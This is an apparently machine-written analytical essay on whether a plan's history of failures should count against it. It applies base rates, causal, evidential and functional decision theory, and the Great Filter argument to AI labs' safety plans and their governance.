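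He also gives a domestic example. Standard light boxes had not relieved a woman's winter depression, so he built a much brighter light, which did. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, he writes that some people would never try putting up 130 light bulbs, because they assume a diligent researcher would already have done it if it worked.

How good that assumption is depends on how many people were looking. If an idea works, and each of N capable people independently has a probability q of trying it, the chance that nobody has tried it yet is

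(1 − q)ᴺ

With q at 10 percent, this is about 0.5 percent for fifty people and 59 percent for five. An untried idea is therefore suspicious only in a crowded field. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's 2013 remark about the rope, but much less to a large lab today, whose plan resembles those of its competitors.

His example of the Bank of Japan has not held up so well. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* argues that he was mistaken about it and that this undermines a key point in the book. The light bulbs are a better example, but trying them carries little risk. Anyone who does finds out within weeks whether they help, and can take them down if they don't. Someone who wrongly trusts a safety plan for superhuman AI may not get a second attempt. The lesson she can take from the light bulbs is to try unusual ideas where failure is harmless, which doesn't require believing they will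 work.

### Five questions for a claimed exception

A plan is *distinctive* here if it has a feature that past failures lacked and that changes the chance of success. A planner can learn from a list of failures whether they lacked the feature, but not how common it is among successes, and she needs both to calculate a likelihood ratio. If there are no successes to examine, she has to argue from what caused the failures. She can use five questions to test her claim that the plan is distinctive.

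1. Did the past failures lack this feature?
2. Did the people behind them claim to have it?
3. Does it act on whatever made them fail?
4. Did she name it before she knew how those cases turned out?
5. Can an outsider check that she has it?

It matters whether other planners claimed the same feature, because such claims are easy to make. Suppose 10 of 100 past plans had an unusually careful team, and half of those succeeded. A tenth of the other 90 succeeded, so the overall success rate is 14 percent. Now suppose 80 of the 100 claimed to have a careful team, including all 10 that did, and 12 of those 80 succeeded, or 15 percent. A planner's claim to have a careful team therefore raises the estimate of her chance of success by about one percentage point, while an outside check proving that she has one raises it to 50 percent.

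The cause of failure matters because removing one cause leaves the others. In the earlier invented example, the lab had a 60 percent chance of keeping its plan and a 21 percent chance of success overall. A feature that guaranteed the lab would keep its plan would raise the overall chance of success to 35 percent. This is a large improvement, but the plan would still probably fail.

Naming the feature before reading the record of failures protects a planner against searching for excuses. Suppose she lists 50 features of her plan, all irrelevant to success and each found in half of all plans, and the record contains four independent failures. The chance that all four lacked a given feature is 1 in 16, so she can expect to find about three features that set her plan apart from every failure, and each will look like a reason for hope. If she chooses one feature in advance, the chance that it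 misleads her in this way is only 1 in 16.

Yudkowsky's 2013 claim that he thought differently from philosophers does poorly on these questions. Many philosophers, including Descartes, have also announced a new method. If Wei Dai was right that philosophers failed because nobody could check their answers, a new way of thinking would not fix that. Yudkowsky did name the difference before he knew how his project would turn out, but outsiders had no good way to check it except to wait for results.

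### What today's labs could claim

A lab might point to its governance as a reason to set the failure rate aside, but earlier labs also relied on special arrangements. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Anthropic's governance structure as unique, but that structure did not stop the company from withdrawing its promise to pause. Good governance can protect a lab's mission from its investors, but it doesn't make a rival slow down. Outsiders also can't predict from a company's founding documents whether its directors would use their powers when doing so was expensive.

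A cautious culture is harder to verify. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's is relatively strong but still inadequate. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned in February. According to VKTR's *A World in Peril*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it is to let values govern actions. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that another researcher, who left in September, thought neither Anthropic nor its competitors were acting responsibly. Resignations are ambiguous evidence, because a company that hires people who worry about AI will lose some of them over it, while a careless company may have nobody who would resign in protest. Decisions that require a sacrifice, such as Anthropic's training delay, are better evidence, and outsiders can at least see whether the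 delay lasts as long as the company said it would.

The claim that AI will do the alignment research is more likely to be a real exception, because no earlier group had such help. Shulman made a version of it in the 2013 discussion of MIRI's chances, well before today's systems. He argued that if 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety in under 50 years, then 100 to 500 AIs of modest ability running 1,200 times faster could do it in under a month. The speed alone would reduce 50 years to 15 days. The AIs could check one another's work, and people could give them small tasks with verifiable answers, such as proving a lemma in a form a computer can check.

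Wei Dai replied that such systems might be much better at making AI more capable than at the philosophical side of safety. He also worried about supervision, because at the speed Shulman described, each AI would produce more than three years of work a day and people could examine only a tiny part of it. Shulman accepted that the approach was risky and depended on how much safety work the early systems could speed up. Using AIs as researchers addresses the cause of past failures if those plans lacked skilled labour, but not if the difficulty is recognising a correct answer. It may not help with competition either, since rivals can also use AI to move faster. An outsider could look for results that people can verify without trusting the AI that produced them.

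A lab that is ahead of its competitors can slow down without losing the race, so a lead directly addresses one cause of failure. In 2013 Wei Dai put most of his hope in some group gaining a large lead. But the lead has to be long enough. Lifland expects making AI safe to take years, while Amodei sees leads of about a few months at most among American companies. If both are right, a plan that relies on such a lead still has most of its original problem. Only one lab can be ahead at a time, so labs can't all count on having a lead. The leading lab also has to be willing to use up its lead by slowing down, which may be difficult after years of working to get it.

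### The belief that only one lab can be trusted

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He left in the late summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026, updated 1 December), he argues that the company's belief that it is different has changed how it behaves.

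He takes the case for that belief seriously. Anthropic's founders thought it would be better if the people developing advanced AI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. Zarkesh believes they were sincere and that the company selects altruistic employees. A lab at the frontier can influence the rest of the industry, and he credits Anthropic with valuable alignment research, precedents for transparency and work on regulation. He also gives it a great deal of credit for letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next training run and moving researchers to safety work. If the other labs are less careful, the world may be safer with Anthropic ahead of them.

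He worries that if Anthropic is the lab most likely to do good, there is an altruistic reason to keep it in front, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety that help it stay there. By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. He thinks Anthropic has made the race faster, partly by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google.

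Zarkesh also thinks the belief gives Anthropic a reason to keep distrusting its competitors, because the better they look, the weaker its excuse for racing them. Employees have a similar motive, since people who have built their identity around altruism find it painful to consider that their work may do harm. He writes that he did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026).

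He is one former employee, and people who leave a company are more likely than those who stay to think badly of it. Anthropic's competitors may also be as careless as its staff fear, even if that belief is convenient, and the company scored slightly higher than they did on the Future of Life Institute's index. But if the leaders of four labs each believed that only their own lab could be trusted, at least three of them would be wrong, and all four would have the same reason to race.

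A lab's belief that it is more careful than everyone else is also a comparison with other labs, whereas a failure rate is about whether a plan is good enough. The lab could be right and still have a plan that will probably fail. Mowshowitz makes this distinction when he says that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be insufficient.

Distrust between labs can undermine the plan. Amodei hopes that competitors will copy Anthropic's safety practices. But EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports Zarkesh's view that leading by example has less effect when the labs don't trust one another. He wants them to agree on how to slow down, and Faisal reports that he has called for Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to speak directly. In November OpenAI published closely guarded figures on how well its models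 predict text, which could help outsiders compare the labs' progress. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, but he accepts that OpenAI may favour a measure that suits its own position and that such figures are only a rough guide to danger.

A lab could test whether its distrust of a competitor is justified by writing down in advance what the competitor would have to do to earn its trust, and letting an outsider judge when the competitor has done it. Otherwise the lab can always find a self-interested motive for whatever the competitor does next.

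## Does choosing a plan count against it? Causal and evidential decision theory

The pessimist's last step was to count her own choice of a plan as further evidence against it. Whether that evidence is also a reason to choose a different plan can depend on which theory of rational choice she follows, causal or evidential decision theory.

### Two ways to score a plan

In both theories, an option's score is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by a probability. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), the chooser uses the probabilities she would have after learning that she had taken the option. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the possible states of the world, and U(Sᵢ & A) is the value of doing A in state Sᵢ, then

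EDT score of A = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(Sᵢ & A)

Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), she works out what A would bring about in each state and weights the states by how likely she thinks they are now:

CDT score of A = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ) × U(Sᵢ & A)

This is the philosopher David Lewis's version, one of several in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. It works only if her act can't affect the states. The encyclopedia gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is a waste of effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He mistakenly treats passing as a fixed state, when studying makes it more likely. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore requires the states in a decision table to be independent of the acts. A pessimist makes the same mistake as the student if she reasons that her plan will either succeed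 or fail, so it doesn't matter which plan she picks.

For a lab choosing a safety plan, the two possible states might be "the lab is rushed" and "the lab is careful". If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, U is the chance of success when a lab of that type follows the plan. Both formulas therefore include the plan's effects. They differ only in whether choosing the plan should change the probability the lab assigns to being rushed.

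The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow says that CDT is about improving the world and EDT is about giving yourself good news about it. Usually the same act does both. Huttegger (2023) notes in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that the theories differ only when an act is evidence for something it does not cause.

### The smoking lesion

The standard example is an imaginary world in which smoking does not cause lung cancer, but smokers get it far more often because a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which 99 percent of people with the lesion develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1 percent of people without it. The person deciding values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

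Suppose nearly all smokers have the lesion and almost no nonsmokers do. Under EDT, not smoking scores 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and smoking scores 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. A person who simply applies the EDT formula will give up smoking, even though this doesn't protect her. Under CDT, she gives the lesion the same probability whether or not she smokes, so smoking scores $1,000 more, whatever that probability is.

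The statistician Radford Neal writes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) that he knows of nobody who denies that she should smoke. Many defenders of EDT agree, and argue that a more careful use of their theory gives the same answer.

A safety plan could be like smoking in this example. Its adopters might usually fail because labs that were going to fail anyway are drawn to it.

### Three explanations of a bad record

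Suppose 15 percent of the labs that adopted plan P succeeded. The rate may be low because the plan is bad, because the problem is hard, or because the labs that pick P would fail with any plan. The invented figures below compare P with an alternative, Q, under each explanation.

| Why most of P's adopters failed | Success among labs that chose P | Success among labs that chose Q | Effect on a lab's chances of choosing P over Q |
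|---|---|---|---|
| P is a bad plan | 15% | 50% | 35 points worse |
| The problem is hard | 15% | 10% | 5 points better |
| Labs that tend to fail pick P | 15% | 50% | 5 points better |

If P is a bad plan, choosing it lowers a lab's chance of success, and the lab should choose Q under either theory. If the problem is hard, and equally hard for all labs, adopters of every plan mostly fail. A lab then learns nothing about itself by choosing P, so under either theory it should take the small advantage that P offers. But if labs turned to P only when they faced an unusually hard version of the problem, that difficulty would be like the lesion, a common cause of the choice and the bad outcome.

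The theories can disagree when P would improve any lab's chances but failure-prone labs tend to pick it. Adopting P is then a sign that a lab's chances are poor.

A lab cannot tell from the success rates alone whether P is a bad plan or a plan that failing labs tend to choose, because the rates are the same in both cases. It would have to compare similar labs that chose different plans, or see what happened when someone assigned plans at random. In one of Neal's versions of the smoking story, researchers randomly assign people to smoke or not to smoke and find no difference in cancer rates. Nobody can randomly assign safety plans to labs, and there are too few labs for good comparisons. The four companies that weakened or dropped their pause pledges were all in the same race, so their record may reflect a hard problem more than any shared fault.

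The planner described at the start, whose tastes drew people like her to the worse plans, has evidence that her plan is bad as soon as she notices that it appeals to her, before she has chosen anything. In that example, 16 of the 60 plans that her type passed over succeeded, or 27 percent, so under both theories she should look among those. The pessimist's argument is therefore well supported when choosing a plan is a sign that the plan is bad, and decision theorists disagree only about cases where the choice is a sign that the planner is bad at planning.

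### A lab that may be rushed

In an invented example that isolates that disagreement, half of all labs are rushed and half are careful. Rushed labs choose plan P 90 percent of the time, careful labs choose it 10 percent of the time, and all other labs choose plan Q. The chances of success are as follows.

| Type of lab | Success with P | Success with Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rushed | 10% | 5% |
| Careful | 60% | 55% |

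Plan P raises a lab's chance of success by 5 percentage points over plan Q, whether the lab is rushed or careful. But labs that choose Q succeed more often overall. Of 1,000 rushed labs, 900 choose P and 90 of those succeed. Of 1,000 careful labs, 100 choose P and 60 of those succeed. So 150 of the 1,000 labs that choose P succeed, or 15 percent. Of the labs that choose Q, 100 are rushed and 5 of those succeed, while 900 are careful and 495 of those succeed. That makes 500 out of 1,000, or 50 percent.

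A lab that doesn't know its type and simply applies the EDT formula will use these two figures:

EDT score of P = 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%

EDT score of Q = 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 55% = 50%

It therefore chooses Q. Under CDT, the lab weights both plans by its present belief that it is equally likely to be rushed or careful:

CDT score of P = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% = 35%

CDT score of Q = 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 55% = 30%

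It therefore chooses P. Its belief about its type doesn't affect this result, because P is better for both types.

The 35-point gap between the plans' records combines two effects. With the same plan, careful labs do 50 points better than rushed ones, and the share of careful labs is 80 points higher among Q's adopters, so the mix of labs gives Q a 40-point lead. Q itself is 5 points worse than P. Under EDT the lab counts both effects, and under CDT it counts only the 5 points that its choice would cause. The theories would still disagree if the link between carefulness and plan choice were much weaker. If rushed labs chose P 56 percent of the time and careful labs 44 percent, Q would still have a slightly higher EDT score.

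A lab that knows its type chooses P under both theories, because P scores 10 percent against Q's 5 if the lab is rushed, and 60 against 55 if it is careful. But the theories agree only when the lab is about 99 percent sure of its type. Suppose other evidence makes a lab 95 percent confident that it is careful, while rushed and careful labs still choose each plan at the same rates as before. Choosing P would then be surprising, and would raise the chance that the lab is rushed from 5 to 32 percent. The EDT scores are 44 percent for P and 55 percent for Q, so the theories still disagree.

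A lab that has chosen P, and has no other evidence about its type, should conclude that it is probably rushed and forecast a 15 percent chance of success, not 35 percent. A follower of CDT who still forecast 35 percent after choosing P would be ignoring evidence. She can accept that her choice is bad news and still think it was right, because by then she gives Q only a 10 percent chance. A follower of EDT also forecasts 15 percent for P, but the two disagree about whether that forecast was a reason not to choose it.

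### Real uncertainty about causes

In the example, the lab knows that its type explains the record. A real lab would have to allow for the possibility that P is simply a bad plan. Let w be the probability it gives to this, with the success rates then being 15 percent for P and 50 percent for Q in any lab's hands. Its CDT scores are

P: 15% × w + 35% × (1 − w)

Q: 50% × w + 30% × (1 − w)

Q has the higher score whenever w is more than 1/8. So if the lab thinks there is a 13 percent chance that the record reflects the plan itself, it should choose Q under CDT as well. A lab following CDT can ignore the record only if it is at least 87.5 percent confident that the mix of labs explains it, and few labs could be that confident about a handful of failures.

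A lab's type may also be easier to change than a lesion. Choosing a slower plan could give a rushed lab time to hire people and test its systems properly. Suppose Q turned one in five rushed labs into careful ones early enough for them to do as well as other careful labs. A rushed lab's chance of success with Q would rise from 5 to 15 percent, and Q's CDT score for a lab unsure of its type would rise to 35 percent, equal to P's. If Q reformed rushed labs more often than that, it would be the better choice under CDT, because choosing it would help make the lab careful as well as being a sign that it already was.

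### Knowing one's own motives

The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that EDT, properly applied, leads people to smoke in the lesion case. The lesion can cause someone to smoke only by affecting what she wants or believes. If she notices a craving, she already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence. This argument is known as the *tickle defence*, after the noticeable urge, or "tickle", on which it relies.

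It uses a fact about probability called *screening off*. If a cause C produces both a sign S and an effect E, then someone who knows about C learns nothing about E from S:

P(E | C & S) = P(E | C)

As Huttegger explains, Eells assumed that a common cause leads a rational person to act by producing beliefs and desires that make the act look best to her. Someone who knows her own beliefs and desires can therefore put aside the evidence her act would provide, even if she doesn't know whether she has the lesion.

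A lab could use the same defence. Suppose rushed labs tend to pick P because they want an early release, which 90 percent of rushed labs and 10 percent of careful labs want. Labs that want an early release nearly always pick P, the others nearly always pick Q, and the exceptions have nothing to do with type. This would produce almost the same record as before. But a lab that knows it wants an early release can already conclude that it is 90 percent likely to be rushed, whichever plan it picks. Its EDT scores are 15 percent for P and 10 percent for Q. A lab that knows it does not want an early release has scores of 55 percent for P and 50 percent for Q. Both labs choose P, as they would under CDT.

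The lab that wants an early release still expects to fail 85 percent of the time. The tickle defence changes what the lab should choose, but it does not improve the forecast for P.

The defence depends on labs knowing their motives. Suppose the leaders of 100 labs sincerely deny wanting an early release, but the leaders of 20 are mistaken. Those 20 labs pick P and the other 80 pick Q, again with very few exceptions. If one of the 100 picks P, it is almost certainly among the 20. Its choice is better evidence of its motive than its leaders' account, so the EDT scores return to about 15 and 50 percent.

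Zarkesh's account of his time at Anthropic suggests that this worry is realistic. The people who write a company's safety plan may also not know why the board approved it.

Philosophers have raised the same problem for individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis and John Pollock objected that some people don't know their beliefs and desires or don't act on them, and that a theory of rational choice should give these people good advice too. Paul Horwich added that a person may know what she believes and wants without knowing how these produce her choice. Eells answered with a version in which the person keeps updating her beliefs as she deliberates. Howard Sobel replied that the theories still don't agree in every case, and that even where EDT leads to the right act, it does so for the wrong reason.

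Deliberation can supply some of the missing self-knowledge. Huttegger describes a feedback loop, first studied by Brian Skyrms. A person leaning towards an act treats that leaning as evidence about the world, recalculates how good each act is, and may then lean differently. By the time she is ready to act, she may have already accounted for all the evidence her choice provides. Skyrms showed that the loop does not reliably make the two theories agree. Huttegger changes one of Skyrms's assumptions and gets much wider agreement, with conflict remaining only where the chooser expects not to be "fully effective as an agent". Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, extends this approach to a case in which choosing either option is evidence that the other would have been better.

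A lab might not be fully effective in this sense if investors or later managers can change the plan its leaders chose. The encyclopedia notes that, in Huttegger's account, conflict can also arise when someone predicting the choice knows more than the chooser about how she decides. An outsider who has watched many labs choose their plans could be in that position.

### Ahmed's case for following the evidence

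Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, accepts the tickle defence in the smoking case. Neal quotes his answer to the suggestion that the lesion might work by making people follow CDT instead of EDT. Ahmed says a realistic lesion would also produce more smoking among people who had never heard that smoking was a sign of it. CDT and EDT don't conflict for these people, so the lesion must be affecting something else, such as their desires. Likewise, if rushed labs picked P long before anyone had published its failure rate, favouring CDT was not why they picked it.

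But Ahmed does not think that self-knowledge always removes the conflict. He considers two people who deliberate in the same way and must each decide whether to cooperate. One of them may know all her beliefs and desires, and notice every inclination as she deliberates, but she can't know what she will conclude until she has decided. Her decision is therefore still evidence about what the other person will do, and Ahmed thinks she should act on that evidence.

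Rushed labs could resemble each other in this way. Suppose they have the same goals and information as careful labs but stop looking for flaws sooner. Their leaders would not detect this by examining their motives, because the difference lies in how they weigh arguments. They would learn whether they tend to rush only by making the choice.

Neal constructs a smoking case like this, in which everyone wants to smoke and knows about the lesion. The lesion can therefore produce the correlation between smoking and cancer only by affecting how people decide. Eells had ruled this out by assuming that rational people would all use the correct decision rule. Neal replies that decades of argument among careful philosophers show how easily people get the rule wrong. He still thinks one should smoke, because even if people who reason well got cancer more often than people who reason badly, nobody could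 protect herself by reasoning badly.

Defenders of EDT have a well-known argument based on *Newcomb's problem*. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Under CDT you take both, because the money is already in place and you get $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains. Under EDT you take only the closed box, and people who do so usually leave with a million. Defenders of EDT argue that if taking both were the better choice, the people who do it would be rich.

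The lab that chooses Q can make the same argument, because half of Q's adopters succeed and only 15 percent of P's do. I think the argument is weak here because it compares a group made up mostly of careful labs with a group made up mostly of rushed ones. Among rushed labs, P's adopters succeed twice as often as Q's. Neal makes a similar point with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills everyone's closed box if most people would take only that box, and leaves everyone's empty otherwise. Those who take both boxes always end up $1,000 richer than those who take one, even though they expect to be poor.

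### Choosing Q for the good news

A lab that chooses Q because of its EDT score also has a problem afterwards. It now believes it is 90 percent likely to be careful, and careful labs do better with P. It therefore estimates that P would give it a 55 percent chance of success and Q only 50. But switching to P would be evidence that it was rushed after all, and its estimate for P would fall to 15 percent.

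The good news may also be false. The labs in Q's record chose it because they were careful, or for whatever other reasons labs had at the time. No past lab in the example chose Q because it had read the statistics, so a lab that does so now faces the reference class problem again. The 50 percent applies to that lab only if choosing Q in response to its record is as good a sign of being careful as choosing Q used to be.

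Yudkowsky and Soares make a related criticism of the smoking case. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking and the lesion would not be correlated. The example works only if the person deciding reasons differently from everyone else without knowing it. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers stop using it. In the lab example, 30 percent of labs would succeed if they all switched to Q to get the better news, compared with 35 percent if they all switched to P.

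Pollock raised another difficulty by imagining that a person facing Newcomb's problem could pay $500 for a genetic test that would reveal what the predictor had expected. He thought she should take both boxes whatever the result, so she should take both without buying the test. According to Neal, Ahmed answers that she faces different problems before and after the test, because beforehand her act is still a symptom of something she doesn't know.

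Suppose an auditor offers to find out for free whether a lab is rushed. The lab will choose P whatever the auditor finds, so if accepting the audit is no evidence about its type, it expects a 35 percent chance of success. If it refuses and chooses Q, its EDT score is 50 percent. A lab following EDT should therefore refuse the audit, and should even pay to avoid it. A defender of EDT could answer that careful labs are more likely to accept an audit, so accepting would also be evidence of success. But the lab would then be accepting because doing so is a sign of being careful, not because of what it might learn.

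Lewis had something like this in mind when he wrote that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with him in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, but they don't think Newcomb's problem proves him right, because followers of some other theories also take only one box. Rewarding a lab for not finding out how careful it is seems a serious defect in a rule for choosing a safety plan.

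Better self-knowledge would not fix every such defect. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor has sent it because either the house is free of termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't. If she follows EDT, she pays, because paying would mean that the house is fine. Paying does nothing about termites, and she would pay even if she knew her own motives perfectly.

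### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third rule, *functional decision theory* (FDT). Its followers treat a choice as the output of a procedure, like the answer a calculator gives. They ask which output would lead to the best results, including results that arise because something else has run or modelled the same procedure.

The three rules differ in what the chooser imagines changing. Let V be the value of the outcome, a the act she is considering, and F the output of her decision procedure. The operator *do* comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets something to a given value, changes whatever depends on it, and leaves the rest of the world as it was. Each rule picks the act with the highest expected value of V:

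EDT: E(V | act = a)

CDT: E(V | *do*(act = a))

FDT: E(V | *do*(F = a))

Someone who follows FDT takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. The predictor has modelled her reasoning, so when she imagines her procedure giving a different output, she also imagines a different prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare her and the predictor to two calculators working on the same sum in different places. In the smoking case she smokes, because the lesion would still be there if her procedure gave a different output.

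In their calculation, she doesn't know whether she has the lesion, so she doesn't know whether she has the desires that go with it. People with those desires run one version of the procedure and people without them run another. If the chance that she has the lesion is p, then having the version run by people with the lesion choose smoking is worth p × $1,000, since she runs that version only if she has the lesion. The chance of cancer is the same in both scenarios she compares.

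The lab example works the same way as long as being rushed resembles a lesion. The lab was rushed or careful before it considered P and Q, and would have been whatever its procedure concluded. Under FDT it therefore chooses P, as under CDT. If rushed and careful labs run different procedures and the lab can't tell which one it is running, the lab gives P an advantage of 0.5 × 5, or 2.5 points. If all labs run the same procedure, the advantage is the full 5 points. Neither figure includes the better record of Q's adopters.

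FDT and CDT can recommend different plans when the outcomes a lab cares about depend on how others reason. For example, a regulator might have predicted the lab's choice and acted on the prediction, or rival labs might be making a correlated choice. A lab following FDT would consider both, even if its choice had no causal effect on either.

FDT's implications are less clear if the way a lab makes decisions is also what makes it fail. Suppose rushed labs stop checking too soon both when they choose a plan and when they test their models. A lab could imagine its procedure choosing Q this once but being just as hasty with the tests, in which case it should choose P. It could also suppose that only a more patient procedure would choose Q, and that such a procedure would test more thoroughly. FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it seems to favour P, since they tell the chooser to imagine a different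 output of her own procedure, not a different procedure. But she needs to know what else would change along with that output, and they acknowledge that nobody has a general method for working this out.

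## The same argument applied to civilisations that may all have failed

In a larger version of the pessimist's argument, the planners are whole civilisations, and the evidence that they failed is that nobody on Earth can see any of them.

### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) starts from the tendency of life to spread into any space it can use. If a civilisation can travel between stars, he reasons, some of its members will do so, even if most would rather stay at home. Within perhaps a million years of arriving somewhere, they would be rebuilding asteroids, planets and stars on a scale visible to astronomers. Astronomers have seen no sign of this, so Hanson concludes that none of the billion trillion or so stars in our past universe has produced such an expansion. The Great Filter is his name for whatever stops almost all matter from giving rise to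 a civilisation that spreads through space.

Hanson divides the path into nine stages: a suitable star system, a molecule that reproduces itself, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present state, and rapid colonisation of space. At least one step must be far less likely than it looks. If the unlikely steps are all in the past (an early filter), humanity has already been lucky and may have a long future. If an unlikely step is still to come (a late filter), many civilisations may have reached our stage, but almost none got further. Hanson thinks a radio signal from aliens would be bad news, because the easier it was for life to get this far, the more of the filter must lie ahead.

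He hoped that people who knew the filter was ahead could improve their chances. They might protect ecosystems at the expense of economic growth, avoid dangerous physics experiments, or build sealed refuges where a few people could survive a disaster.

### Shulman's argument

Carl Shulman (2012), in *Future Filter Fatalism*, doubts that knowing about the Great Filter would be enough to get us past it. Suppose most of the filter lies ahead, so that almost all civilisations like ours fail. Then almost none of them adopt a strategy that works. If humanity adopts some strategy S, that is strong evidence that S won't work. To expect success, we would need to think S very good on its merits and also be very confident that we were "highly unusual" in adopting it or anything as good. Knowing about the filter does not make us unusual, since other civilisations could also wonder why they saw no one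 else.

A formula makes this more exact. Suppose N other civilisations reached our stage, a share q of them tried S, and S works with chance s. If they succeeded or failed independently, the probability that none of them succeeded through S is

(1 − qs)ᴺ

When s = 1, this is the earlier formula for the chance that nobody has yet tried an idea. The table is for 1,000 civilisations and a strategy that works one time in ten.

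| Share that tried the strategy | Chance that none succeeded through it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | about 5 in 10²³ |
| 1 in 100 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |

If half of the civilisations tried S, about 50 should have succeeded, and a silent sky would be almost impossible. If one in a thousand tried it, we should expect silence, because on average only one civilisation tried and it probably failed. Silence is therefore overwhelming evidence against strategies that many civilisations would try, but hardly any evidence against rare ones.

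We don't know q, though, and our own choice is evidence about it. Suppose we think it equally likely that S works a tenth of the time or never, and equally likely that half of all civilisations try it or only one in a thousand. The silence rules out the case where S works and is common. The other three cases stay about equally likely, which leaves a 31 percent chance that S sometimes works. But we have also adopted S ourselves, which is 500 times more likely if S is common. Taking this into account lowers the 31 percent to about 0.2 percent.

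That is why Shulman asks for confidence about being unusual, not just a feeling of originality. He thinks a civilisation might meet the condition if S had become possible only through a bizarre fluke. The evidence is about the strategy as well as the civilisation that chose it, so it matters under both causal and evidential decision theory.

Shulman also allows that a strategy may improve our chances while leaving us almost certain to fail. If S raised the chance of getting past the filter from one in a million to one in 100,000, all 1,000 civilisations could have adopted it and there would still be a 99 percent chance of a silent sky. Silence is therefore no reason to reject such a strategy, though it is a reason not to expect any widely used strategy to do much better.

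"Success" here means spreading visibly through space. A civilisation that survived for a billion years on its own planet would count as a failure, although many people drawing up a safety plan would welcome that outcome. The argument therefore applies to survival only if surviving civilisations usually expand.

### Strategies that others would have tried

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no aliens when there seem to be so many places for them to arise. In *The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management*, Miller and Felton (2017) argue that other civilisations are most likely to have tried strategies that are cheap, have few side effects and look likely to work, so we should lower our estimate of how well any such strategy would work.

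Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, quote several of their suggestions for finding something new. One is to use knowledge that older civilisations could not have had. If the universe had not expanded enough a billion years ago for anyone to detect dark energy, they could not have used a strategy based on it. Another is to look for planets that physics experiments have destroyed, since the remains might reveal what went wrong.

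However, strategies are often rare because they look bad. Suppose an obvious strategy has a 60 percent chance of being sound, an odd one has a 5 percent chance, and a sound strategy works one time in ten. The obvious strategy then has a 6 percent chance of success and the odd one 0.5 percent. Now suppose 1,000 civilisations failed before us, 500 of which tried the obvious strategy and one the odd one. The obvious strategy's chance falls to practically nothing, while the odd one's falls only to about 0.45 percent. But this makes the odd strategy the better bet only for someone who is more than 92 percent sure that those failures happened.

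### Death in Damascus

Shulman compares a civilisation facing a late filter to a man in a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper used in 1978. The man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew they were to meet in Aleppo.

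*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) turns the story into a decision problem. A woman values her life at $1,000 and can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death, who predicts people perfectly, decided yesterday where to go and can't change his mind. She survives only if they end up in different cities.

Neither choice is stable under causal decision theory. If she is sure she will stay, she is also sure that Death will be in Damascus, and since her choice can't move him, she would do better to flee. Once she is sure she will flee, she expects him in Aleppo and would do better to stay. Let p be her probability of staying, which is also her probability that Death is in Damascus. The two options are then worth

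stay: 1,000 × (1 − p)

flee: 1,000 × p − 1

When p is 0.9, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899, so she leans towards fleeing to Aleppo. But leaning that way lowers p, which makes fleeing look worse. The two options are worth the same only when p is 0.5005, and on one account of deliberation she should keep revising her beliefs until p reaches that value.

According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, James Joyce thinks she may then go to either city, while Frank Arntzenius thinks the theory determines what she should believe but not what she should do. Either way, she values both options at $499.50 even though both are certain to kill her. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* reports Yudkowsky's objection to Joyce that in this state she would pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if she survives. She would also want to turn back as soon as she noticed herself setting out for Aleppo.

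Levinstein and Soares prefer functional decision theory, under which she treats Death's prediction as changing with her choice. She then expects to die in either city, so she stays and saves the dollar. Evidential decision theory leads to the same choice, though they think for the wrong reason.

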